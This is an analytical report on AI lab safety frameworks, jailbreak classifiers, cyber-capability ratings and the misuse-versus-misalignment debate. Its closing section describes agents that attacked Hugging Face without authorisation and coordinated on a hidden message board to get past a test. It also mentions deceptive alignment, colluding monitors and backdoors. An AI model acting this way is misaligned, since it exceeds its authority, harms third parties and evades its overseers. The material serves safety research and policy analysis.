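The main safeguard came from a research paper by Sharma and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The classifiers are language models that Anthropic trained to check conversations between a user and Claude. A classifier of this kind needs many examples of dangerous exchanges, and real ones are rare. Anthropic's solution was to generate them from a set of written rules, in four steps:

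1. Staff write a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into prohibited uses, clearly permitted uses, and uses that could be legitimate but bear on the danger.
2. They use the constitution to generate artificial requests and answers of all three types.
3. They create further variations of these examples, and add a large collection of harmless requests and answers so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything about biology.
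4. They train the classifier on the result, to block harmful exchanges and let permitted ones through.

If biologists identify a new danger, staff can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without waiting for someone to attempt the misuse.

The original system had two classifiers, one that checked the user's request and one that checked Claude's answer as Claude produced it and could stop the answer partway through. The second classifier could catch attacks that the first missed, because even if an attacker disguises the question, the answer still has to contain the dangerous information. On Opus 4, the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons.

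Anthropic also added classifiers that examine conversations after the user has received an answer. These can take more time and computing power, but they can't block that answer. The company pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. When it learns of a new one, it has a language model write many similar attacks and trains a classifier on them. This works well against close variants of the attack but less well against different attacks. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need can get an exemption from some of the blocking.

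### Attacks blocked, harmless requests refused, and computing cost

A filter can miss an attack or block a harmless user, and it costs money to run. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it described the results qualitatively, saying that the classifiers could "substantially reduce" successful jailbreaks while adding only "moderate compute overhead". Testers had still found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic said it had fixes.

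*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presented a successor system meant to use less computing power and refuse less. The system judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, which makes harmful exchanges harder to hide in a code. It also uses probes, small programs that check the model's internal activity for signs of danger.

Most of the saving should come from checking in stages. Suppose a thorough check takes a quarter as much compute as producing the answer. Running it on every exchange adds 25% to the compute used. If a lighter first check forwards only one exchange in 20, the thorough check adds 1.25%, plus the compute for the first check. The drawback is that attacks missed by the first check never reach the thorough one. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, starting with a fast classifier that detects whether a conversation is about biology.

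Wrongly blocked requests are a bigger problem than they appear from error rates alone, because so few requests are dangerous. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a filter catches all of these but also blocks one harmless request in 1,000. Out of 10 million requests, it blocks 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

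Anthropic's later changes suggest that its own filters had this problem. In 2026 it began to release its top model in two versions, Claude Fable for everyone and the less restricted Claude Mythos for vetted users. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce mistakes, but still barred sensitive subjects such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that in early testing of Fable 5.2 that autumn, biology blocks fell by about another 40% from the previous version and cybersecurity blocks by about 60%.

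If people had kept asking the same questions, about 9% of the original biology blocks would remain after both cuts. Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in the previous version. If so, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. But the number of blocks removed doesn't show how many had stopped somebody dangerous, so outsiders must rely on Anthropic's account. Anthropic has also made mistaken blocks less disruptive for users by having an older Claude model answer the biology and hacking questions that Fable blocks.

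Anthropic now tests the filters largely with software. In October 2026 it reported that it had met a goal, set in February, of building an automated system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme combined. The comparison used its biological weapons classifiers, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, and the company judged the result itself.

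### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, replacing the four risk levels of the 2023 version with two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

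OpenAI's first important High rating, like ASL-3, concerned biology. In June 2025 the company said its models were approaching the High threshold and it was strengthening its safeguards. In July it rated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use websites and software for a user, High in biology and chemistry. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

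Six months later OpenAI was dealing with the top level. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating for an unreleased model, Astra. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them, without human help
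- it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal

OpenAI immediately paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments and limited network access. It kept testing the model for three more weeks. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, but its training data might have contained some of the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed that summer in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then watched it break out of a well-defended browser and, separately, take full control of a well-defended operating system.

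OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) rated Astra Critical, the first time the company had used that rating. The evidence is much firmer than Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4, because Astra did the dangerous thing itself. OpenAI was still grading its own model, but it said it was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers, who can judge whether the flaws are real.

The rating delayed parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI had stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, and it kept its largest run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for the urgency, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to misuse. OpenAI said the safeguards for a Critical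 model must cover both criminals who use the model and a model that attacks without permission.

OpenAI combined refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring against criminals. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, five would get at least one answer from Astra about 36% of the time and from Sol about 93% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and the classifiers would stop some of these answers, but the calculation shows why a company also has to notice people who keep trying. OpenAI made Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky.

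The new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI warned that the checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Only a small group of testers could use them at first, though OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version that refuses requests for advanced hacking.

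By late October OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the Critical threshold, to its paying customers at half the price per word of the model it replaced, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI kept the protections built for Astra. The framework allows such a wide release because it restricts dangerous models only until OpenAI considers their safeguards sufficient. Protection against misuse therefore depends on that judgement, and millions of people now have access to a model that would be among the most dangerous hacking tools in the world if its safeguards failed.

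### From biology to hacking

The main ratings show how the leading misuse concern moved.

| Date | Model | Subject | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN weapons | ASL-3 protections, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | High, as a precaution |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Biology and chemistry | Lower threshold treated as met, higher one not |
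| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Cybersecurity | Critical |

One reason is that models became very good at programming, which labs worked hard on because customers pay for it. Another is that hacking needs no laboratory. Even if a model explains how to grow a virus, a novice still has to grow it, and novices often failed in the 2025 trial. But when a model writes a working attack on a browser, most of the job is done, and testers can run the attack to see if it succeeds.

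Help with hacking is also harder to restrict. Few people outside research need detailed help with dangerous biological viruses, but many companies need to find flaws in their own software, as the White House had recognised in 2023. This is probably why both companies adopted two levels of access. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has used successive Claude models to find and fix its own bugs.

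Anthropic's business now depends on this work, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and the company credits the safeguards on hacking and biology with allowing it to offer Fable to everyone.

### The disputed line for new biological weapons

Biology remained a serious concern, but the argument moved to a higher threshold. By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It meets the second, CB-2, if it could do the work of experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

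In its report on Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the first threshold as met and judged that the model fell short of the second, higher one. It called the latter "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company also revised the definition of the higher threshold that year. Redefining a threshold as models approach it invites suspicion, but a vague definition isn't much use either.

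Later tests of Mythos 5.2 show why the judgement is difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on hard research problems, some of them about viruses that infect only bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier Claude. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed that the model hadn't reached the threshold, but complained that Anthropic had never said what score would have changed its mind, so a series of small improvements might take a model past the threshold without anyone noticing.

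Outside reviewers wanted better evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more trials with people and commission independent assessments. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* noted that Anthropic had added protections against new weapons even though it judged that Mythos 5 hadn't reached CB-2. It proposed official warning levels between the thresholds, based on which obstacles a model removes for an attacker. These levels would at least describe Anthropic's existing practice, since it had also added protections to Opus 4 before determining whether that model had reached a threshold.

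### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its protections weren't ready. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider it had dropped the commitment because of "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

The argument is that a careful company that stops alone hands the lead to competitors who may take fewer precautions, and loses its influence over them. In November, Amodei (2026) made a broader version of this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might pull ahead. He thought Anthropic could do more good by showing that responsible practices are possible and getting other companies to copy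 them. He added that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and outside reviews. It also sets out what the company thinks the whole industry should do, and an appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors.

Critics considered this a broken promise. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that no Anthropic employee they had spoken to said the policy depended on other companies adopting something similar. The commenter argued that if the policy had always been conditional, the company could have written that down. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that some people now thought such promises worthless, and that many expected Anthropic to make some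 effort but not to do anything that would seriously interfere with its business.

The critics are right about the text. Anthropic said in 2023 that it was adopting the policy unilaterally, and it already had rivals then. Anyone who relied on the promise, including employees who joined because of it, has reason to be annoyed. But the company's board could always change the policy, and the old pledge is not publicly known to have forced a pause. Its main practical effect was to make Anthropic build the ASL-3 protections in time, which it had done by February 2026.

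In October, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin gave several reasons for doubting Anthropic, including the new policy. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended the company's record by listing decisions that had been costly for it, such as its very aggressive biology filters and a delay to Mythos. Mowshowitz accepted that these were costly but thought that circumstances had forced some of them on the company.

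Anthropic has since shown that it will sometimes slow down without a rule requiring it. On 30 November it announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that staff could work on security and monitoring. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reported that staff had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay counts in the company's favour, but Anthropic chose its length and can end it at any time, whereas the old pledge specified in advance what would make the company stop.

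### Framework changes in the last months of 2026

Anthropic revised its policy four more times by July 2026. It had then issued five versions in less than five months, compared with four in the previous two and a half years. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes but makes it harder for outsiders to know which promises are in force.

The outside reviews have produced some public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators*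 (2026), the company based the decision on what it expected from future models rather than on what current ones had done. This was again a precaution, but this threshold concerns the danger that AI development outruns human control, which doesn't require a malicious user.

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework. On 18 November it announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had begun to require safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its next use. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

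At the end of November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed requiring every lab to prove its safeguards adequate whenever its models were about to pass an agreed level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and did not specify who would enforce them. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it measures general ability and does not directly measure what a model can do with viruses or hacking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that labs' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. For the first level, OpenAI wants the proof to focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

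## Google DeepMind's 2025 agenda and the line between misuse and misalignment

Labs used capability thresholds to decide when to add protections against misuse, but this left unclear how the work related to the older problem of building AI systems that do what their developers intend. Google DeepMind gave the clearest answer in April 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is the lab's research plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. It concentrates on two dangers, misuse and misalignment, and gives a technical strategy for each.

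The plan gives misuse the same standing as misalignment but a shorter chapter, about 14 pages compared with 38. Shah and colleagues also write that they are most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its true aims. The misuse chapter may be shorter partly because labs could borrow from banks, social networks and computer security teams, which have dealt with malicious customers for decades, whereas nobody has long experience of managing an AI system with aims of its own.

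The plan covers only severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. For most risks, Shah and colleagues would release a technology in stages, watch for problems and then fix them. They consider this too dangerous when a single incident could be catastrophic, so they want protections ready before there is clear evidence of a need. They also think it plausible that by 2030 an AI system will match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, so they favour methods that a lab could quickly add to its existing training process.

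### Four areas of risk

The agenda divides the ways AI could cause harm into four areas.

| Area | What happens | Main cause | Covered by the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the AI cause harm, against the developer's wishes | The user is an adversary | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend | The AI is an adversary | Yes |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it | The world is complex | No |
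| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems together cause harm, and no single one is at fault | Incentives and culture | No |

The labs, including Google DeepMind in its own Frontier Safety Framework, sort their thresholds by subject, such as biology or hacking. Shah and colleagues instead grouped risks that similar remedies could address, which depends largely on who, if anyone, means harm. A lab can check a malicious user's identity, refuse their requests and close their account. If the model is pursuing a harmful goal, the lab has to retrain it or restrict what it can do. Hacking a power station is therefore misuse if a criminal asks a model to do it, and misalignment if the model knowingly does it against its developer's intentions and without a malicious user.

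Some cases belong to more than one area. For example, a misaligned model might get a criminal to help it steal its own weights. Shah and colleagues would combine the remedies for misuse and misalignment in such cases. They don't claim that their four areas cover every risk.

The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on what it means for a model to know something. Shah and colleagues define knowledge very broadly, so a model can know things it can't put into words. They count it as misalignment if a model rejects loan applications because the applicants belong to a minority, since the cause lies in the model or its training and researchers could in principle find it there. A chatbot that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral.

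### Where the 2016 accidents went

Mistakes are the nearest successor to the accidents in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Google DeepMind's public summary, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), even calls them "accidents". But most of the 2016 paper's five problems now fall under misalignment. A cleaning robot that disables its vision so it sees no mess is exploiting a flaw in its objective, which the agenda lists as one of the two sources of misalignment. The other source is a goal that fits the training data but leads to bad behaviour in new situations, a form of the old problem of distributional shift. Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a robot that its designer can't check often, is now the first step in the plan for misalignment. A robot that puts a wet mop on an electrical outlet because it doesn't know any better still falls under mistakes.

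Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because they think ordinary safety engineering can handle most of them. An AI system that makes a mistake isn't searching for weaknesses in its safeguards as a criminal would, so defences strong enough to stop an adversary should usually stop mistakes too. Mistakes also come from a lack of ability or information, so they should become rarer as companies build better models, which they want to do anyway. For cases that need more assurance, the agenda suggests keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions before it carries them out, and releasing it in stages.

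This argument is reasonable for power cuts and bad medical advice, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge two exceptions. An AI system doing original research might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and armed forces might use unreliable systems because they fear falling behind a rival. In both cases a more capable model could make the problem worse, because people would trust it with more tasks.

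Google DeepMind's agenda excludes structural risks, such as people gradually handing political and economic decisions to AI or dictators using it to make their rule more secure, for a different reason. No lab can solve such problems by changing its own model, and people disagree about what would count as a solution. Better alignment methods could still help indirectly. Once governments have decided what they want, these methods could give them more control over how models behave.

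### How the agenda deals with misuse

Shah and colleagues start with threat models, in which the lab describes who might want to cause severe harm, which of the model's abilities they would use, how the attack would work and how much damage it would do. AI could give one person expert knowledge and the equivalent of a large workforce, so that they need fewer accomplices, and it could help them avoid surveillance. Police, courts and other institutions would need time to adapt. The agenda ranks biological research as a greater concern than chemical, radiological or nuclear research because an infection can spread, defence is difficult and the barrier to entry is relatively low.

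The lab derives a capability threshold from these threat models, then needs dangerous-capability evaluations to find out how close a model is to that threshold. These evaluations can be multiple-choice questions, open questions marked by experts, tasks the model carries out by itself, or trials with human volunteers.

Shah and colleagues list three familiar difficulties with such tests: thresholds are often abstract, researchers can't ethically run the real task in full, and labs can't test constantly and so need a safety margin.

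A low score also proves little if the testers didn't try hard enough. An attacker might fine-tune a stolen model, give it software tools or find a better way to phrase requests. In one case the agenda cites, researchers improved a model's results on a hacking test by up to 20 times, partly by letting it use tools and reason step by step. Testers should therefore use a version of the model whose safeguards don't hide its abilities, and try about as hard as a motivated attacker would. They have no obvious point at which to stop, because somebody can always find another improvement.

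If the model is too capable, the lab adds several layers of safeguards. It first trains the model to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues don't expect this training to be enough. They cite research finding that it mostly changes the first few words of an answer, and note that researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on similar attacks against image classifiers without solving the problem.

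Making the model unable to help would be better than teaching it to refuse. Ideally, restoring a dangerous ability would take an attacker as much effort as creating it from scratch. A lab can try to filter dangerous material out of the training data, but it would have to classify an enormous number of documents and would misclassify some. It can also try to make a finished model forget the material, but researchers dispute whether existing methods remove the knowledge or only make it harder to reach.

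The next layers work outside the model. The first is monitoring, in which the lab looks for users trying to get at a dangerous ability, starting with checks that take little compute and examining doubtful cases more closely. The lab can then end the conversation, tell the model to refuse or switch the user to a weaker model. The second is access restrictions, which limit the most dangerous abilities to people the lab has vetted. Shah and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which have to verify their customers' identities, check them against lists of suspected terrorists and watch for unusual activity. A customer might also have to explain in advance how they plan to use the model.

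All these measures fail if somebody steals the weights, so the agenda includes security measures such as giving staff access only when they need it, protecting the computers that hold the weights, and eventually keeping the weights encrypted even while the model is running. It also suggests helping society defend itself, for instance by using AI to repair software flaws in power networks or to detect a new epidemic early by monitoring sewage.

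A separate team then tries to break the safeguards. The team starts with the lab's written argument for why the safeguards are good enough, identifies its assumptions and looks for cases where those assumptions fail. For example, if the argument depends on a classifier detecting questions about one stage of making a biological weapon, the team tries to ask about that stage without triggering the classifier. Real attackers may spend far more time than the testers can, so the lab gives the testers advantages such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

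The results go into a safety case, the kind of argument that OpenAI began to require in 2026. In the simplest safety case, the lab argues that the model isn't capable of causing severe harm. If that is no longer true, the lab has to argue that its safeguards would stop an attacker. Google DeepMind could still use the simpler argument in April 2025, when it thought existing models didn't meaningfully help anyone cause severe harm. Over the following months, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped relying on it for some of their best models.

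The argument from safeguards is much harder to make well. Red-teaming can show how many hours an expert needs to get a dangerous answer, but nobody can reliably convert those hours into the probability of an attack. Shah and colleagues admit that early safety cases will rely heavily on qualitative evidence. The method helps a lab order its work sensibly, but someone still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

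### Methods that serve both purposes

The plan for misalignment has two lines of defence. The first is to train a model with the right aims. The second, which researchers often call AI control, is to prevent severe harm even if that training fails. For this second line, Shah and colleagues treat the model as a company might treat an employee it doesn't fully trust, and they use many of the same methods as the work on misuse.

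| Method | Against a malicious user | Against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Could the model help someone cause severe harm? | Could the model cause severe harm if it tried? |
| Training on difficult cases | Find jailbreaks and train the model to resist them | Find situations where the model behaves badly and train it to behave well |
| Monitoring | Watch for users seeking dangerous help | Watch for harmful actions by the model |
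| Access limits | Restrict who can use dangerous abilities | Restrict which systems and data the model can reach |
| Red-teaming | Testers play a malicious user | Testers make the model play the attacker |

This is firmer support for the claim that misuse research helps with misalignment than Anthropic had in 2023, when it described its biology tests as practice for later risks. For example, a lab that builds a fast monitor can adapt much of it to watch both its users and its own models.

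There is no reason to expect an AI monitor to help a terrorist, but if the lab's models are misaligned, the monitor may be misaligned too and fail to report what another model is doing. A safety case against misalignment, unlike one against misuse, therefore has to consider collusion between AI systems.

The first line of defence has the least in common with misuse work because its central problem is that people may be unable to tell whether a very capable model's work is good. A lab doesn't need special methods to recognise that it shouldn't help someone make nerve gas, but even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check a model-written contract of several thousand pages. In a method called debate, a second copy of the model looks for flaws and the two copies argue in front of a human judge, who may then have to read only a few disputed lines. Researchers hope that honesty will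 be the winning strategy, but experiments have had mixed results.

### Whether to drop the distinction

Richard Ngo thinks misuse and misalignment overlap enough to abandon the division between them. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, he observed that AI systems were changing from tools into agents. A criminal has to do much of the work when using a tool, but can give an agent a goal and leave it to carry out the attack. From then on, the attack differs from one by a misaligned agent mainly in who started it.

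Ngo gave several technical parallels between misuse and misalignment besides monitoring. A saboteur can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model suddenly behave differently. Detecting one is similar to detecting a deceptive model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave. Misaligned models might also send each other hidden messages that work like jailbreaks.

Ngo also thought the distinction was unhelpful for governments. People usually discuss biological weapons as a misuse risk involving terrorists, which suggests keeping powerful models out of public hands. But states have built some of the worst biological weapons, and a state will have capable AI whether or not companies publish their models. Someone worried mainly about states might prefer open models, because defenders could use them too. Ngo suggested thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups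 of people and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. He argued that outsiders usually wouldn't need to know whether the people or the AI systems were in charge.

He is largely right about monitoring and access limits, and the agenda's own methods support him. But Shah and colleagues have a good technical reason to keep the distinction. Researchers can assess misalignment on a given input by examining the model, since its aims are part of the model. To assess misuse, they also need to know about the user and the circumstances. If a doctor and a poisoner ask the same question about nerve agents, researchers can't tell which of them is asking by examining the model.

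The distinction between misuse and misalignment also affects how a company should respond to an attack. If a customer ordered the attack, the company should close the account and find out how the request got through. If the model acted without being asked, closing accounts won't help, and the company may have to withdraw the model. Ngo's example of biological weapons shows that "misuse" covers very different actors who need different policies, but this is a reason to divide the category further rather than merge it with misalignment.

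### Structural causes

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objected to the older division between accidents and misuse. He argued that "accident" makes a catastrophe sound unpredictable when people may have seen the danger and not taken it seriously enough. For example, a company might know its model needs more testing but release it because a competitor is about to release one. If the model then does great damage, it isn't misuse, because nobody intended the result. But calling it an accident directs attention to the faulty model and away from the competition that made the company hurry.

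Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's agenda, disagreed in the comments. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes "accidents" and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to excuse the company, because it implies that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that people would conclude that developers only needed to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that discourage care.

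Steven Byrnes, another commenter, defended the distinction because it helps newcomers. In his experience, people who hear that AI might kill everyone tend to assume that a villain would be using it, even after he repeatedly tells them otherwise. He wanted a convenient way to describe a catastrophe that the people who switched on the system didn't want. Krueger accepted that the 2016 paper had probably needed the simplification to make that point, but he thought it was a poor guide to where the risks come from.

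The 2025 agenda partly answers Krueger by giving structural risks their own area. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the agenda, and Remco Zwetsloot had argued in 2019 that people should consider how technology shapes competition and conflict, in addition to considering misuse and accidents. But the agenda leaves structural risks out of its research plan.

Krueger's concern also applies to misuse. If Google DeepMind blocks dangerous requests and a competitor with an equally capable model doesn't, an attacker can use the competitor's model. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and call governance at least as important as the technical work. Their plan could therefore succeed on every technical measure and still fail to prevent an attack. The technical categories are still valid, because a lab needs to know which problems its own engineers can solve, but the availability of other labs' models limits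 how much safety any single lab can promise.

### Whether better alignment makes misuse easier

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025), a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that success against misalignment could increase the danger from misuse. An AGI with the wrong goals might try to take power from people, because power is useful for almost any goal. An AGI that reliably pursues its operators' goals avoids that danger, but gives those operators extraordinary power. It would also be far more useful to someone trying to set up a dictatorship than an AGI that ignores orders.

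Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment methods plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. They don't claim that the risks of misalignment and misuse must always trade off. They accept that the relationship depends on the technique and the circumstances, and that some approaches to alignment might not increase misuse at all.

Whether alignment reduces misuse depends on whom the model is aligned with. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as how far a system acts as its developer intended. If the developer doesn't want to help terrorists, a better-aligned model is more likely to refuse them, so alignment in this sense reduces misuse by customers. A model that does whatever its user wants would not refuse them.

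GPT-4 illustrates the difference between misuse and misalignment. OpenAI first trained it to be as helpful as possible and later trained it to avoid harm. One tester told the early version that he was a radical who wanted to slow down AI, and it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. In one sense this version was better aligned with its user than the one OpenAI released, but it was much more dangerous. OpenAI used similar training methods for both purposes, so their effect on misuse depended on which behaviour the company rewarded.

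This answers the objection for ordinary customers, but not for people who control the model. Guest and colleagues call the risk from such people the "bad principal problem". A developer could misuse its own model, and a thief could remove the refusals while keeping the training that made the model obedient and useful. Google DeepMind counts only harm that goes against the developer's wishes as misuse, so its definition covers the thief but not the developer. This limit is understandable in a company's plan for its own products, but it leaves out a dictator who builds an AGI or a lab whose leaders want to seize power.

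Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend robustness, AI control and above all good governance. Guest and colleagues suggest keeping malicious groups away from large computing clusters and limiting the publication of the most powerful models' weights. Robustness and AI control overlap with Google DeepMind's plan. Governance and control of computing clusters require governments, since a lab can't be relied on to restrain itself. The tradeoff between misalignment and misuse risks is a good reason to combine alignment with other safeguards, but not to do less alignment research, because a model that nobody can control would also be dangerous.

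### Whether misuse work diverts effort

Labs have limited numbers of safety researchers and limited computing power for them, so work on misuse could leave less for misalignment. The case for accepting this is mostly about timing. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, an online post, argues that people will be able to use AI to do serious harm deliberately well before any AI system is capable enough to do such harm through misalignment. Amodei had put the risks in the same order in Senate testimony. One commenter objected that this seemed to mean abandoning the problem of controlling AI for a different one.

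Even if misuse does come first, a lab may need to start on misalignment now. For example, if the danger from misuse is three years away and takes two years to solve, while the danger from misalignment is eight years away and takes ten, the lab should already be working on misalignment. To decide how to divide its staff, a lab needs to estimate how long each problem will take to solve as well as which danger will arrive first, and nobody has a good estimate of how long it will take to solve misalignment.

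Worrying about misuse might also change how fast a lab develops AI. According to *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns*, a lab that considers itself responsible and mainly fears malicious users has a reason to race to build powerful defensive AI. Someone who thinks alignment is difficult and will take a long time would regard racing as one of the worst things a lab could do. Racing could therefore increase the risk from misalignment even if the lab kept all its alignment researchers on that work.

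Misuse and misalignment work share methods, which weakens the complaint that misuse work diverts staff from misalignment. Someone who improves monitoring or protects model weights is helping with both problems. Google DeepMind's agenda also gives misalignment far more space than misuse, though chapter length is only weak evidence of how a lab uses its resources. The complaint is stronger against narrower projects, such as teaching a classifier to recognise questions about particular pathogens, which have little value against a misaligned model. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to know how labs divide their staff and computing power between shared and narrow projects.

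The evidence for the complaint about racing is mixed. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because it feared that less careful developers might take the lead. But concern about misuse has also slowed development. OpenAI decided to delay its largest training run partly because of the risk from Astra's hacking abilities.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published AI models and data, although no user had asked them to. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. An internal research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of the activity (Underhill, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*). The agents also got into OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

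OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July and later asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour. METR found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while trying to work out how to get past a common hacking test.

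On 27 June, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reported that OpenAI later concluded the behaviour had first emerged in May and the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

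The incident fits Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment much better than its definition of misuse, since only the developer had given the agents a task, and it didn't want them to attack Hugging Face. The incident also resembles reward hacking, but these agents could break into another company, while the cleaning robot of 2016 could only disable its own vision.

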